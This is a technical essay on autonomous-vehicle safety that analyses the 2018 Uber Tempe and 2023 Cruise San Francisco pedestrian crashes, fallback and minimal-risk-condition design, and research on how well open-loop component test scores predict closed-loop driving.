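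When the operator began her training, Uber's test cars carried two people, one in the driver's seat and one who noted events on a laptop. In the autumn of 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. The company said that a new tablet had made recording events simpler and that the change allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB noted that a second person could have spotted hazards and reminded the operator of her duties. Having someone beside her would also have made it harder for her to watch television.

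### The company and the control structure

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, the division that developed the ADS, had more than 1,000 employees but no safety manager whose sole job was to assess the risks of road testing. The head of operations took on those duties without experience in safety management. NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* notes that the division had a technical System Safety team but no separate team for operational safety. The division also had no formal safety plan and relied instead on Uber's eight company "norms", none of which mentioned safety.

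The Tempe site had 254 operators and 16 supervisors. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. From April 2017 to February 2018, Uber found that 18 operators had broken the rule against phone use. Its disciplinary policy called for dismissal, but the company dismissed nine and gave the other nine extra training. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the crash, and she had received a bonus for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

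The next table sets out these people and systems as an STPA control structure. The beliefs listed for people and organisations are inferred from their decisions.

| Controller | What it controlled | Missing or unused feedback | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of Arizona | Conditions for road tests | Required no safety plan from companies with an operator in the car | A person in the car makes special conditions unnecessary |
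| Uber's managers | Number of operators; braking rules; which safeguards were on | No systematic assessment of the combined risk | One operator will catch what the software misses |
| Supervisors | Operators' conduct | Camera recordings that they seldom watched | Operators are following the rules unless someone reports otherwise |
| Operator | Steering and braking in an emergency | The road ahead; no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact | The car can manage without her |
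| Uber's ADS | Path, speed and braking | The object's earlier positions; whether the operator was watching | The object will not cross, and the operator will handle an emergency |
| Volvo's braking system | Emergency braking | Everything, because it was off | None |

The ADS relied on the operator to handle emergencies while she relied on it to watch the road, much like the planner and the fallback layer in the hypothetical mid-block crossing. In Tempe, the ADS also had no information about whether she was watching, and it did not tell her that it was suppressing braking. An STPA of this control structure could have produced the constraint that the ADS may suppress braking only if the operator is attentive and is alerted immediately.

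Even that constraint would not have been enough by itself. An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have left the operator less than a tenth of a second to react, because she could have stopped the car only by braking immediately at close to the limit of the tyres' grip. An operator could have prevented this crash only by noticing the pedestrian without help from the software.

Uber had some of the necessary knowledge. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them to expect this, using motorised dummies on a closed course. Yet the software did not assign such pedestrians the goal of crossing the road. In effect, the company relied on its operators to handle this hazard, then cut their number from two per car to one.

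The city had also given pedestrians conflicting cues. The central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a path, but also signs telling people to use the crosswalk. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks.

### What the NTSB concluded and what Uber changed

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Tests of the pedestrian's blood had found methamphetamine at a level that strongly suggested impairment.

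The NTSB included the software's faults among its 19 findings but did not mention them directly in its statement of probable cause. Eleven of the findings concern Uber's design, management or later corrections, and only two concern the operator's attention. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote separately that the crash was "predictable and avoidable".

Uber stopped road testing the day after the crash and resumed it in December 2018 with these changes:

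- The ADS keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes.
- It can predict that a pedestrian will cross away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer suppresses braking, and it brakes hard even if this can only soften a crash.
- Braking can build up at 20 m/s³ instead of 5 m/s³.
- Volvo's warning and braking systems stay on. Uber moved its own radars to another frequency, and the two companies agreed which system has priority in which circumstances.

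Each car again carried two people. A new camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber limited the tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and a top speed of 40 km/h.

Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that the new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began to brake more than 4 seconds before impact. This would have prevented the crash. But the new version also included other changes, so the simulation does not show which ones mattered. The correct label suggests that the classifier had improved, and a better classifier might have prevented the crash even under some of the old rules. Uber also knew exactly which crash the software had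 to avoid, which made the task easier than preparing for future crashes.

The low speed limit makes it hard to judge what Uber gave up by removing suppression. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but only for tests at up to 40 km/h. It did not test whether the same software would have braked for imaginary obstacles at 72 km/h, the problem that led it to introduce suppression.

### Whether every component met its specification

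People who regard safety as an emergent property could describe the crash as one in which every component met its specification, and much of the evidence fits that description. The NTSB found that the ADS reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car. The sensors detected the woman in good time. The prediction system discarded her tracking history as designed, action suppression lasted exactly one second, and the alert sounded when it should have.

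An empty fault log is weak evidence, however, because it shows only that the system passed the checks Uber had programmed, such as whether a sensor had stopped sending data. The ADS could not detect that "bicycle" was the wrong label, so it did not log the error.

The description is clearly wrong about the operator, who broke the specification on which Uber's whole approach to emergencies depended. The supervisors also did little to check that operators followed the rules. The classifier is harder to judge because the NTSB does not publish a requirement for how reliably it had to recognise pedestrians. It failed if Uber required it to recognise every clearly visible pedestrian, but if Uber required only a high average rate, it might have met the requirement despite never recognising one person, just as a traffic light detector might meet such a requirement while missing lights against a low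 sun.

Some causes of the crash were therefore errors. The operator was watching television, and her supervisors did not review her recordings. The missing label was probably also an error, unless the classifier was designed to identify pedestrians only at crosswalks.

Other parts of the failure came from poor specification. The software assumed that unknown objects stand still and that pedestrians away from crosswalks have no goal. A reviewer familiar with city streets could have objected to both rules without knowing anything about the rest of the car. Calling these errors emergent would excuse the designers, as Stoop argues about calling stalls emergent. The decision not to brake when braking could only make a crash less severe was also part of the specification, but it was a deliberate trade-off against false alarms.

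The remaining problems arose from interactions. Unstable labels and a prediction module that discards an object's history when its label changes would each do little harm alone, but together they left the planner without a usable forecast for more than four seconds. Similarly, suppressing the brakes for a second might be acceptable with an alert operator or with Volvo's system as a backup. Uber had a local reason for each decision: to avoid false alarms, to stop radars interfering with each other, and to put more cars on the road. Each decision made the car more dependent on a safeguard that another had weakened.

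The case gives some support to both sides of the argument about emergence. Uber's engineers corrected the known software faults within nine months, mostly by adding or changing requirements on single components, as a sceptic would expect. But to know that the old requirements were inadequate, they had to consider the software together with the street, the Volvo's brakes and the operator's attention. Before the crash, Uber had no safety plan that required this.

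The NTSB's decision to put the operator first is defensible because she had the last good chance to prevent the death, but it is a poor guide to prevention. Another operator would have had the same software, the same empty seat beside the driver and the same unwatched recordings. Uber had already caught 18 other operators using their phones.

Uber could have found many of these faults with tests it already had the means to run. It trained its operators with motorised dummies, and a few runs of the ADS against a dummy pushing a bicycle across an unmarked stretch of road might have exposed the faulty forecasts. According to the NTSB, Uber's internal review after the crash recommended expanding the track tests and requiring the software to pass them before going on the road. Such tests would not have revealed the operator's inattention, because someone who knows she is in a safety test will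 watch the road. Finding out how attentive she was on her 74th trip required someone to review the camera footage.

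## When a safe-stop function causes the harm: the 2023 Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors, hit a pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over out of traffic while she was underneath, dragging her about 6 metres. The car caused this harm by carrying out a response meant to reduce risk, whereas Uber's software in Tempe had held back an emergency response for one second.

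### Fallback functions

When an ADS cannot continue driving normally, a fallback function brings the car to a minimal risk condition. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a paper on what remote operators should do with vehicles in that condition, sorts the triggers for this fallback into faults, reaching the edge of the operational design domain, and unexpected events.

Despite its name, a "minimal risk condition" is a stop that only has to reduce the risk of a crash, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. Other states may carry less risk, and SAE's J3016, which defines the term, disclaims safety as its subject. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) similarly argues that a car that stops without analysing its surroundings may happen to reach a minimal risk condition, but it has not minimised the risk, and the remaining risk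 may still be unacceptable.

Reports that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator list five "degraded states" that its cars could enter after a fault. In the mildest, the car worked normally until the end of its shift. In the second, it could finish its trip under stricter limits and drive back to the depot. In the third, it pulled over at the side of the road. In the fourth, it had lost part of its main driving functions, and slowed gradually while steering away from places such as junctions. In the fifth, it had lost them all and stopped quickly in its lane. Cruise ranked these states by how well the car could still drive, so a car with a worse fault had less choice about where to stop.

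The car followed a separate procedure after a collision. A collision detection subsystem estimated what the car had hit, on which side and how severely. Depending on that estimate, the car either stayed where it was or pulled over.

Each response is safe only under certain assumptions about the scene. Staying put is safe if following traffic can stop or go around, while pulling over is safe if the way to the kerb is clear and nobody is under or against the car.

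### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Neither report covers Cruise's general safety practices, and Cruise blacked out parts of the Exponent report before publication. Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and Smith notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024) that the firm wrote nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. Koopman, who merged the timelines from the two reports, advises readers to assume that both give the most favourable picture possible. That warning applies more to judgements, such as whether the car could have avoided the woman, than to the speeds and times, which Exponent took from the car's logs and cameras.

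At 9:29 p.m. the empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light in the lane nearer the kerb, beside a Nissan with a human driver. Both cars moved off when the light turned green. A woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the robotaxi's lane, and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The table gives times relative to the moment the robotaxi hit her.

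| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk; the robotaxi is moving at 9 km/h |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane; it has reached 22 km/h |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h without braking; the robotaxi is moving at 28 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane; the robotaxi is 6.55 metres from the point of impact |
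| −0.25 | The ADS orders braking and steering, at 31 km/h |
| 0 | The robotaxi's front bumper hits her at 30 km/h |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off to pull over, and later reaches 12 km/h |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest about 6 metres further on |

Without the Nissan's driver, who fled, the robotaxi would not have hit anyone, but its software had not slowed it down earlier when it could have. The robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane because the software correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman notes that California law requires drivers to reduce speed as they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk. By 4.8 seconds before impact, the ADS's forecasts for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them.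 But the planner compared each forecast only with the robotaxi's own path, so it did not react.

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian completely if it had ordered braking 0.78 seconds before impact, the moment she landed in its lane. That leaves no time to detect her, but the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds earlier, in full view of the robotaxi's cameras. Exponent nevertheless concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the ADS had reacted to the first impact, which is hard to reconcile with its own calculation. Its conclusion about human drivers is easier to accept, because it allowed them 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and more than a second to brake, which is longer than the 2.9 seconds available.

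### From a wrong position to the wrong manoeuvre

The perception system had tracked the woman for more than 35 seconds and labelled her correctly. After the Nissan hit her, tracking became intermittent, and the last correct label came 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. The system still detected something in the road ahead, which was enough to trigger braking.

The damaging error in San Francisco was that the car misjudged the woman's position. Losing the label did not affect what happened after the impact, because Cruise had designed the collision response to treat everything that was not a motor vehicle as a possible person. The Uber car had no such precaution for unknown objects.

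The collision detection subsystem detected the impact but recorded it as a side impact instead of a frontal one. It worked out which side of the car had been hit from the positions of tracked objects just before contact. By then the woman was lying on the road so close to the bumper that the car's own body hid most of her from its lidar, leaving only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, in view. The track did not match her actual position. Had the subsystem recorded a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop. For a side impact, it was programmed to make an "outermost lane stop", a manoeuvre to get out of active traffic.

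The pull-over function then acted on this result. The robotaxi was already in a suitable place to stop, in the outermost lane beside a cycle lane marked off with flexible posts. But its stored map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software rejected the position. After standing still for about a twentieth of a second, the car drove on to look for another place to stop. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the pull-over was already under way.

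Two separate errors therefore had to coincide for the car to move. If it had identified the impact as frontal, the map error would have had no effect. The car would probably also have stayed where it was if the map had been correct, despite the wrong diagnosis. In an inner lane, though, the wrong diagnosis alone could have been enough, since the car would have had a real reason to move.

Collision detection wrongly took the struck object to be where perception had last tracked it. That assumption works for another car and for most people standing up, but not for somebody lying against the bumper, where the lidar could barely detect them. The pull-over function then treated the reported side of the impact as a sign that it was safe to move. The car had better information from a wide-angle camera on its left side, which showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The ADS briefly detected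 her legs after the impact but did not classify or track them.

A different fallback ended the dragging. The woman's body resisted the car's motion, and the left rear wheel's rotation stopped matching that of the other wheels. Software that monitors the car for malfunctions put it into a degraded state, and it slowed to a stop over three seconds. The software had wrongly detected a wheel fault, but its response happened to be the right one. Without that response, according to Quinn Emanuel, the car might have kept looking for a place to stop for up to 30 metres.

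Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Koopman takes this as evidence that engineers must also look for functional insufficiencies, where a design is not good enough although it runs as built. The wrong map label and the wrong side of impact were plainly errors, and the collision detector did fail at its job. But how accurate the detector has to be depends on what the car does with its output, so engineers can only set its requirement after looking at the pull-over rule. If the car had stayed still after every collision, it would not have dragged anyone, even after mistaking a frontal impact for a side impact.

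### The recall

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, accusing the company of not disclosing that the car had moved again after its first stop. Two days later Cruise paused its driverless fleet everywhere. On 7 November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The woman received a settlement of more than $8 million, according to a news report cited in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024).

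Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) places the defect in the collision detection subsystem, which could make the car pull over when it should have stayed still. Cruise wrote that this could happen after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. The remedy was an update to the same subsystem, and Cruise stated that a car with the update would have stayed still on 2 October.

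The filing does not explain how the update works. If Cruise improved the estimate of where an impact occurred, the car still depends on sensing a person where its sensors are weakest. If Cruise made the car stay still after more kinds of collision, the car depends less on that estimate but blocks the road more often. The filing also leaves out the faulty map and the planner's failure to anticipate the Nissan's collision. It treats a problem of interaction as a defect in one component. This is practical for a recall, since one change can interrupt the sequence of events, but a safety argument would also have to address the other factors that contributed to the crash.

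Cruise had ceased operations by the time NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, closed its investigation (*ODI Resume*, 2025). Road experience in driverless cars therefore cannot show whether the update worked.

A Zoox robotaxi showed a similar weakness on 8 May 2025, when an e-scooter rider hit the stopped, empty car in San Francisco and fell right beside it. The car began to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that at speeds below 0.5 metres per second, the software could lose track of a person lying immediately next to the car and drive off. Zoox paused its driverless vehicles and updated the software in all 270 affected vehicles within two weeks. No fallback function was at fault, because the car was about to resume travel. A car must know where nearby people are whenever it moves off from rest, and engineers can easily miss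 this requirement if they analyse only the pull-over.

### Matching the fallback to the scene

Whether a car should stop in its lane, pull over or continue depends on facts outside the car.

| Response | A scene where it is right | A scene where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | Somebody is lying under the car | Fast motorway traffic is close behind |
| Pull over | A sensor fails next to an empty hard shoulder | Somebody is lying under the car |
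| Continue | A minor fault appears on a railway crossing | The brakes are failing |

*Automated vehicles* recommends that a vehicle stopped in a motorway lane should rejoin traffic or try to reach the shoulder. However, a faulty vehicle attempting this may swerve into the left lane and stop in a more dangerous place. Staying in the lane carries less risk on urban and rural roads than on a motorway, so the same fault may call for a different response there.

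This makes "if anything goes wrong, the car enters a minimal risk condition" a weak claim in a safety argument. The argument also has to show that the car can tell which kind of scene it is in when the fallback starts. The event that triggers a fallback may also make the car's perception worse, so good average perception is not enough. In San Francisco, the collision that required a decision also put the woman where the lidar could hardly detect her. Suppose that perception misplaces a nearby pedestrian in one case in 1,000 during ordinary driving, but in one case in five just after the car has hit somebody. Only the second rate matters for a post-collision response, and ordinary driving data contain very few cases from which to estimate it.

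Koopman proposes that after a collision a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who may be underneath, and that a short wait for remote staff is justified. The car would block a lane while it waits. He conjectures that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have led designers to favour moving quickly. On a street with a 40 km/h limit, as in San Francisco, a minute's wait would have done little harm. On a motorway at night, the same wait could cause a second crash, so the rule needs an exception for fast roads, supported by its own evidence.

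### Do fallbacks prevent more harm than they cause?

Defenders of fallback functions can reply that these functions prevent far more harm than they cause, and that one terrible case is weak evidence about a function that runs in many routine ones. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) focus on the harm that stops can do, such as obstructing emergency crews, but accept that slowing or stopping reduces the immediate risk of a crash. Public incident records can't show whether stops prevent more harm than they cause, because they leave out the crashes that timely stops prevented. The San Francisco crash offers some support for the defence, since the stop triggered by the wheel mismatch probably spared the woman a much longer dragging.

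Cruise also had evidence that the harm was rare. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), an earlier version of the recall filing, the company used past driving data and simulations to estimate that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of the subsystem once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles. At the estimated rates, the chance of at least one such collision in that distance was between about 5% and 40%, so the crash is consistent with the estimate, but 5 million miles are too few to confirm it.

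Also, a collision that is rare per mile may not be rare across a fleet. If the 950 cars had each driven 100 miles a day, the estimate would mean one such collision every three and a half months to three years.

NHTSA counted 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise vehicles and pedestrians. Five of the conflicts ended in a collision and three in injury. The reports are evidence of how well the cars avoided people, but not of what they did after hitting one. Cruise selected the reports itself, and neither its recall filings nor NHTSA's summary gives the number of crashes that pulling over prevented.

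Fallback functions plausibly do more good than harm overall. That would justify having them, but not any particular rule for choosing between them. To defend the pull-over rule, Cruise would have needed to compare pulling over with staying still in the same scenes. Engineers can replay recorded collisions in simulation with each response and estimate the injuries and secondary crashes. Cruise's three-week review before the recall searched for circumstances in which the harm might recur, but the company published no estimate of the harm that keeping the cars still would have caused.

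## Whether component test scores predict how a vehicle drives

An investigation can show how one crash happened, but not whether better components usually make a vehicle drive better. Any safety argument that infers a crash rate from a detection rate depends on whether they do. To find out, researchers score many detectors or planners on recorded data, use each one to drive a simulated vehicle, and check whether those with the best scores also produce the best driving.

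### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, engineers feed recorded data to a component and compare its output with a reference, such as hand-labelled objects or the path a human driver took. The output doesn't move the car, so the next input is the same whatever the component does. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car according to the output and generates the next scene from the car's new position.

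Suppose a planner steers slightly too far left, so that the car drifts 2 centimetres every tenth of a second. In an open-loop test, each new plan starts from the human driver's recorded path, so the score reflects a series of 2-centimetre errors. In a closed-loop test, the drift adds up to a metre after 5 seconds. The cameras then show the road from the edge of the lane, a view that may not have been in the planner's training data, so its next plan may be worse.

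*RoG-DAgger* (2026) documents this effect in SimLingo, a camera-based end-to-end driver. In CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, SimLingo came much closer to collisions than the car in its training recordings had. Further training guided by its own drives raised its closed-loop score by 5.3 points on a scale of 100.

Simulators also differ in how other road users behave. *NuPlan* (2021) introduced a benchmark built on real drives. It includes non-reactive tests, in which other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does, and reactive tests, in which they respond to the car.

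Open-loop tests are attractive because they are fast. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) reports that scoring a detector on recorded data took about four minutes, while testing it in closed loop took three days.

### Early results

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 neural networks to steer a car in CARLA by imitating an automated expert, which also worked the throttle and brakes. They measured each network's average squared steering error on recordings, then had it attempt 25 trips with other traffic, and looked at results from a town and weather absent from its training. Among the better-scoring half, the correlation between steering error and the share of trips completed was only 0.39. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1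 a perfect one. Signs are left out here except where they matter.)

Two of the networks had similar average errors, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The one that crashed made brief, large mistakes at turns, which hardly affected its average error.

Codevilla and colleagues improved the prediction by changing the recordings. The correlation rose to 0.54 when the recordings included the expert recovering from deliberate steering disturbances, and to 0.77 when they also included views from side-facing cameras. Both changes test the network in positions that a good driver would rarely reach.

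Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed a score for object detectors that reflects how much each error matters for driving. They trained a planner on human driving, gave it first the true list of objects and then the detector's list, and measured how much its forecast of the car's path changed. When they deleted five vehicles from each scene, the nuScenes Detection Score, a standard measure, stayed about the same whether the missing vehicles were near or far, fast or slow, while their own score got worse when the missing vehicles were near or fast.

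Philion and colleagues asked people which set of errors was more dangerous in 75 scenes chosen because the two scores disagreed, and 79% of the 730 responses matched the planner-based score. They did not test driving with the detectors, so the result shows that the planner-based score agrees with human intuition, not that it predicts driving outcomes.

Researchers score end-to-end driving models on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) showed that a model could match the best open-loop planning results on nuScenes using only the car's own motion, without being able to see the road or any pedestrians. Such a model scores well because, in most of the recordings, it is a good guess that the car will keep doing what it is already doing.

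In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found that open-loop and closed-loop scores could move in opposite directions. They tested planners in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, each simulated for 15 seconds. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and the closed-loop figures here are for reactive traffic.

| Planner | How it works | Open loop | Closed loop |
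|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Follows the lane and keeps a safe distance, by a fixed formula | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Open | Learned; uses the lane's centreline and the car's own motion, and ignores other traffic | 86 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed | Simulates 15 plans based on IDM and picks the best | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | As PDM-Closed, with learned corrections to the plan beyond 2 seconds | 84 | 92 |

PDM-Closed and PDM-Hybrid, in the last two rows, drive identically because the simulator's controller uses only the first 2 seconds of each plan, and their plans differ only after that. PDM-Hybrid's learned corrections doubled the open-loop score without changing how the car drove.

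The closed-loop scores may overstate how well the rule-based planners drive. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) warns that IDM may have an unfair advantage because a similar formula controls the simulated traffic. However, IDM scored 76 in non-reactive tests, where that advantage disappears, and beat every learned planner Dauner and colleagues tried. PDM-Closed may also have an unfair advantage, because it chooses among its plans with a formula close to the benchmark's own scoring rules.

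### A detector with better recall and worse stops

An invented example shows how a detector with a higher test score can protect people less. The car again travels at 15 m/s and brakes at 6 m/s², and the planner and brakes together take 0.4 seconds to respond. The camera delivers ten images a second.

The test set has 10,000 images, each with one pedestrian. In 9,000 of them, the pedestrian is far away. The other 1,000 show the first second of 100 crossings in which somebody steps out from behind a parked van 30 metres ahead and stays in the lane. Recall is the share of pedestrians that a detector finds.

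| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, distant pedestrians | 97% | 90% |
| Recall, people stepping out | 70% | 95% |
| Recall, all images | 94.3% | 90.5% |
| Collisions in 100 crossings, if the planner brakes at the first detection | 30 | 0 |
| Collisions, if it waits for three detections in a row | 30 | 10 |
| Collisions, if it needs two detections in the last three images | 30 | 0 |

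Detector A has the better average because most of the images show distant pedestrians, whom the car has plenty of time to detect. Its misses among the people stepping out are clustered in 30 crossings, where it detects nothing for a whole second, perhaps because the person is wearing dark clothes. In the other 70 it detects the person at once. After the one-second delay, the car has only 9 metres left when the brakes respond, and it hits the person at 39 km/h.

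Detector B misses one image in each of 50 crossings, with the misses spread evenly over the second. If it misses the first image, the car loses 0.1 seconds, or 1.5 metres, and still stops 3.75 metres short.

The fifth row shows what happens when engineers have tuned the planner to detector A by making it wait for three detections in a row, so that the car ignores false alarms lasting one image. This rule barely affects A, because A either sees the person continuously or not at all. With B, one missed image restarts the count. If B misses the person in the third image, the planner doesn't order braking until 0.5 seconds after the person appears, and the car hits them at 19 km/h. Replacing A with B would still reduce collisions overall, but it would introduce ten that no test of B alone could reveal. Requiring two detections in the last three images prevents those ten.

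*The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) offers evidence that real planners differ in how they respond to better perception. It compared low-compute perception with a higher-compute version in nuPlan. With the PDM-Closed planner, the higher-compute version worsened the safety result in 44% of the situations where it changed that result. With the IDM planner, the same change affected only 5 of 1,440 situations. Using the higher-compute version only in the best 20% of situations, chosen with hindsight, reduced the safety loss by 14.7%, against 9.8% for using it everywhere. These events were rare, so the percentages are uncertain, but they suggest that better detection can make driving less safe when the planner responds badly to it.

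An average also hides how often a classifier's answers switch, the kind of error that spoiled the forecasts in Uber's test vehicle.

### Where component scores do track driving

Schreier and colleagues found much closer agreement between component test scores and driving than the early work on steering did. They put 16 lidar-based detectors (eight designs, each at two stages of training) into the same driving stack in CARLA and drove 36 routes with each. The nuScenes Detection Score had a correlation of 0.91 with the number of collisions and 0.85 with the Driving Score, which combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. Average precision, a common measure that combines missed objects and false alarms, correlated almost as strongly, at 0.90 and 0.81.

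They also tried scoring detectors by how far their errors shifted the planner's path, an approach similar to that of Philion and colleagues. This did worse, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.77. A score that includes a planner therefore does not necessarily predict driving better, even if people find its results sensible.

The experiment's design helps explain the high correlations. The tracker and planner stayed the same throughout, so the planner could not suit some stacks better than others. Schreier and colleagues also calculated each detector's score from recordings of its own closed-loop drives, which included situations that the detector's errors had led to. Recordings of a human driver would not include those situations. However, calculating the score this way requires the drive that the score is meant to replace.

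*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a Waymo report, supports open-loop testing in another restricted setting. As Waymo trained larger versions of one model with more computing power, failures in closed-loop simulation fell along the same kind of curve as open-loop errors. This result can inform a team's decision about whether to enlarge its current model, but it does not cover a choice between different designs.

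Open-loop tests have also improved. *NAVSIM* (2024) simulates each plan for a few seconds and checks whether the vehicle collides, leaves the road or fails to make progress, instead of measuring the plan's distance from a human's path. Its score agreed more closely with closed-loop results than nuPlan's open-loop score did. The agreement was closer still when the closed-loop runs were cut from 15 seconds to 4, which suggests that part of the gap comes from errors that grow over time.

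*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds a second stage to this kind of test, scoring further plans from views generated in advance near the human driver's route. It reports that the test's scores correlate strongly with closed-loop results, while distance from the human path correlates with them hardly at all. As *LaWanle* (2026) points out, the model still never sees a view that its own plan produced.

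Two recent studies disagree about how far the improved scores can be trusted. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for eight planners on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. The planners ranked in a similar order on both, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but with only eight planners the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.5 to nearly 1. For seven planners scored by distance from the human path, the paper reports a correlation of −0.36, although the figures it lists give about −0.14. Neither value can be distinguished from chance.

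The exception they discuss most is SafeDrive, which scored best of the eight planners on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a time margin from other vehicles. It came third in the open-loop test but fifth in the closed-loop one. Wang and colleagues attribute this drop to its caution, because Bench2Drive can penalise slow driving. Their data fit this explanation poorly. SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than either of the planners that overtook it, and they say their version of Bench2Drive reports slow driving separately from the Driving Score. Some of the drop may be chance, since they note that the same model's score can vary by about 5 points between runs.

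In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar report weaker correlations from tests of 82 versions of one end-to-end driver, TransFuser, on 36 routes in CARLA. Codevilla and colleagues had found two error measures to be among the most predictive, with correlations of about 0.65. In the new tests, those measures had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with the Driving Score. The NAVSIM score was also less predictive in CARLA than it had been on nuPlan.

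Wang and colleagues ranked finished planners with different designs, while Aich and colleagues weakened many versions of one design by switching off random parts of the network. A score could rank the eight planners well without showing which of two versions of TransFuser drives better, and engineering teams most often compare two versions of the same design.

### What makes a score more predictive

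The most direct way to make component test scores better predictors of driving is to weight errors by their consequences. When Schreier and colleagues gave nearby objects more weight in average precision, its correlation with collisions rose from 0.90 to 0.955. Its correlation with the Driving Score, which combines safety and progress, fell because the weighting favours cautious driving that completes less of the route. The choice of score therefore depends on the outcome engineers want to predict, and for a safety argument collisions matter more than the Driving Score.

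*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes measuring how hard the car would have to brake or steer to avoid a collision caused by each perception error. In the worked example, such a score would give little weight to a distant pedestrian who goes undetected in one image and a lot to one who stays undetected for a second at 30 metres. *EPSM* (2025) combines object and lane detection errors, whose dangers can depend on each other, and identifies critical errors that precision and recall miss. Both approaches give reason to expect better predictions, but confirming this requires checking whether detectors that score well also have fewer collisions in closed loop.

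How much a detection error matters depends on the car that uses the detector. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that planner-based scores are comparable only when they come from the same planner. A supplier therefore cannot give a detector one such score that holds for every customer.

Aich and colleagues weighted each error by the model's uncertainty, which they estimated by running the model several times with random parts of it switched off and measuring how much its answers varied. The weighted error had a correlation of 0.69 with the Driving Score, 0.08 better than any earlier measure they tried, and it needed no labelled objects. Using several separately trained models to estimate the uncertainty raised the correlation to 0.80. They repeated the comparison with small remote-controlled vehicles. The weighted error was the best predictor in short, controlled scenes, but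 the unweighted error predicted the Driving Score better on longer outdoor routes.

To predict how a vehicle drives, a planner's score also has to reflect how the vehicle carries out the plan. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) notes that a plan can lie close to the human path and still be hard for the controller to follow. According to *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), earlier work found that improvements in score can reverse when the interface that executes the plan changes. A planner's score on one vehicle is therefore weak evidence of how well it will drive another.

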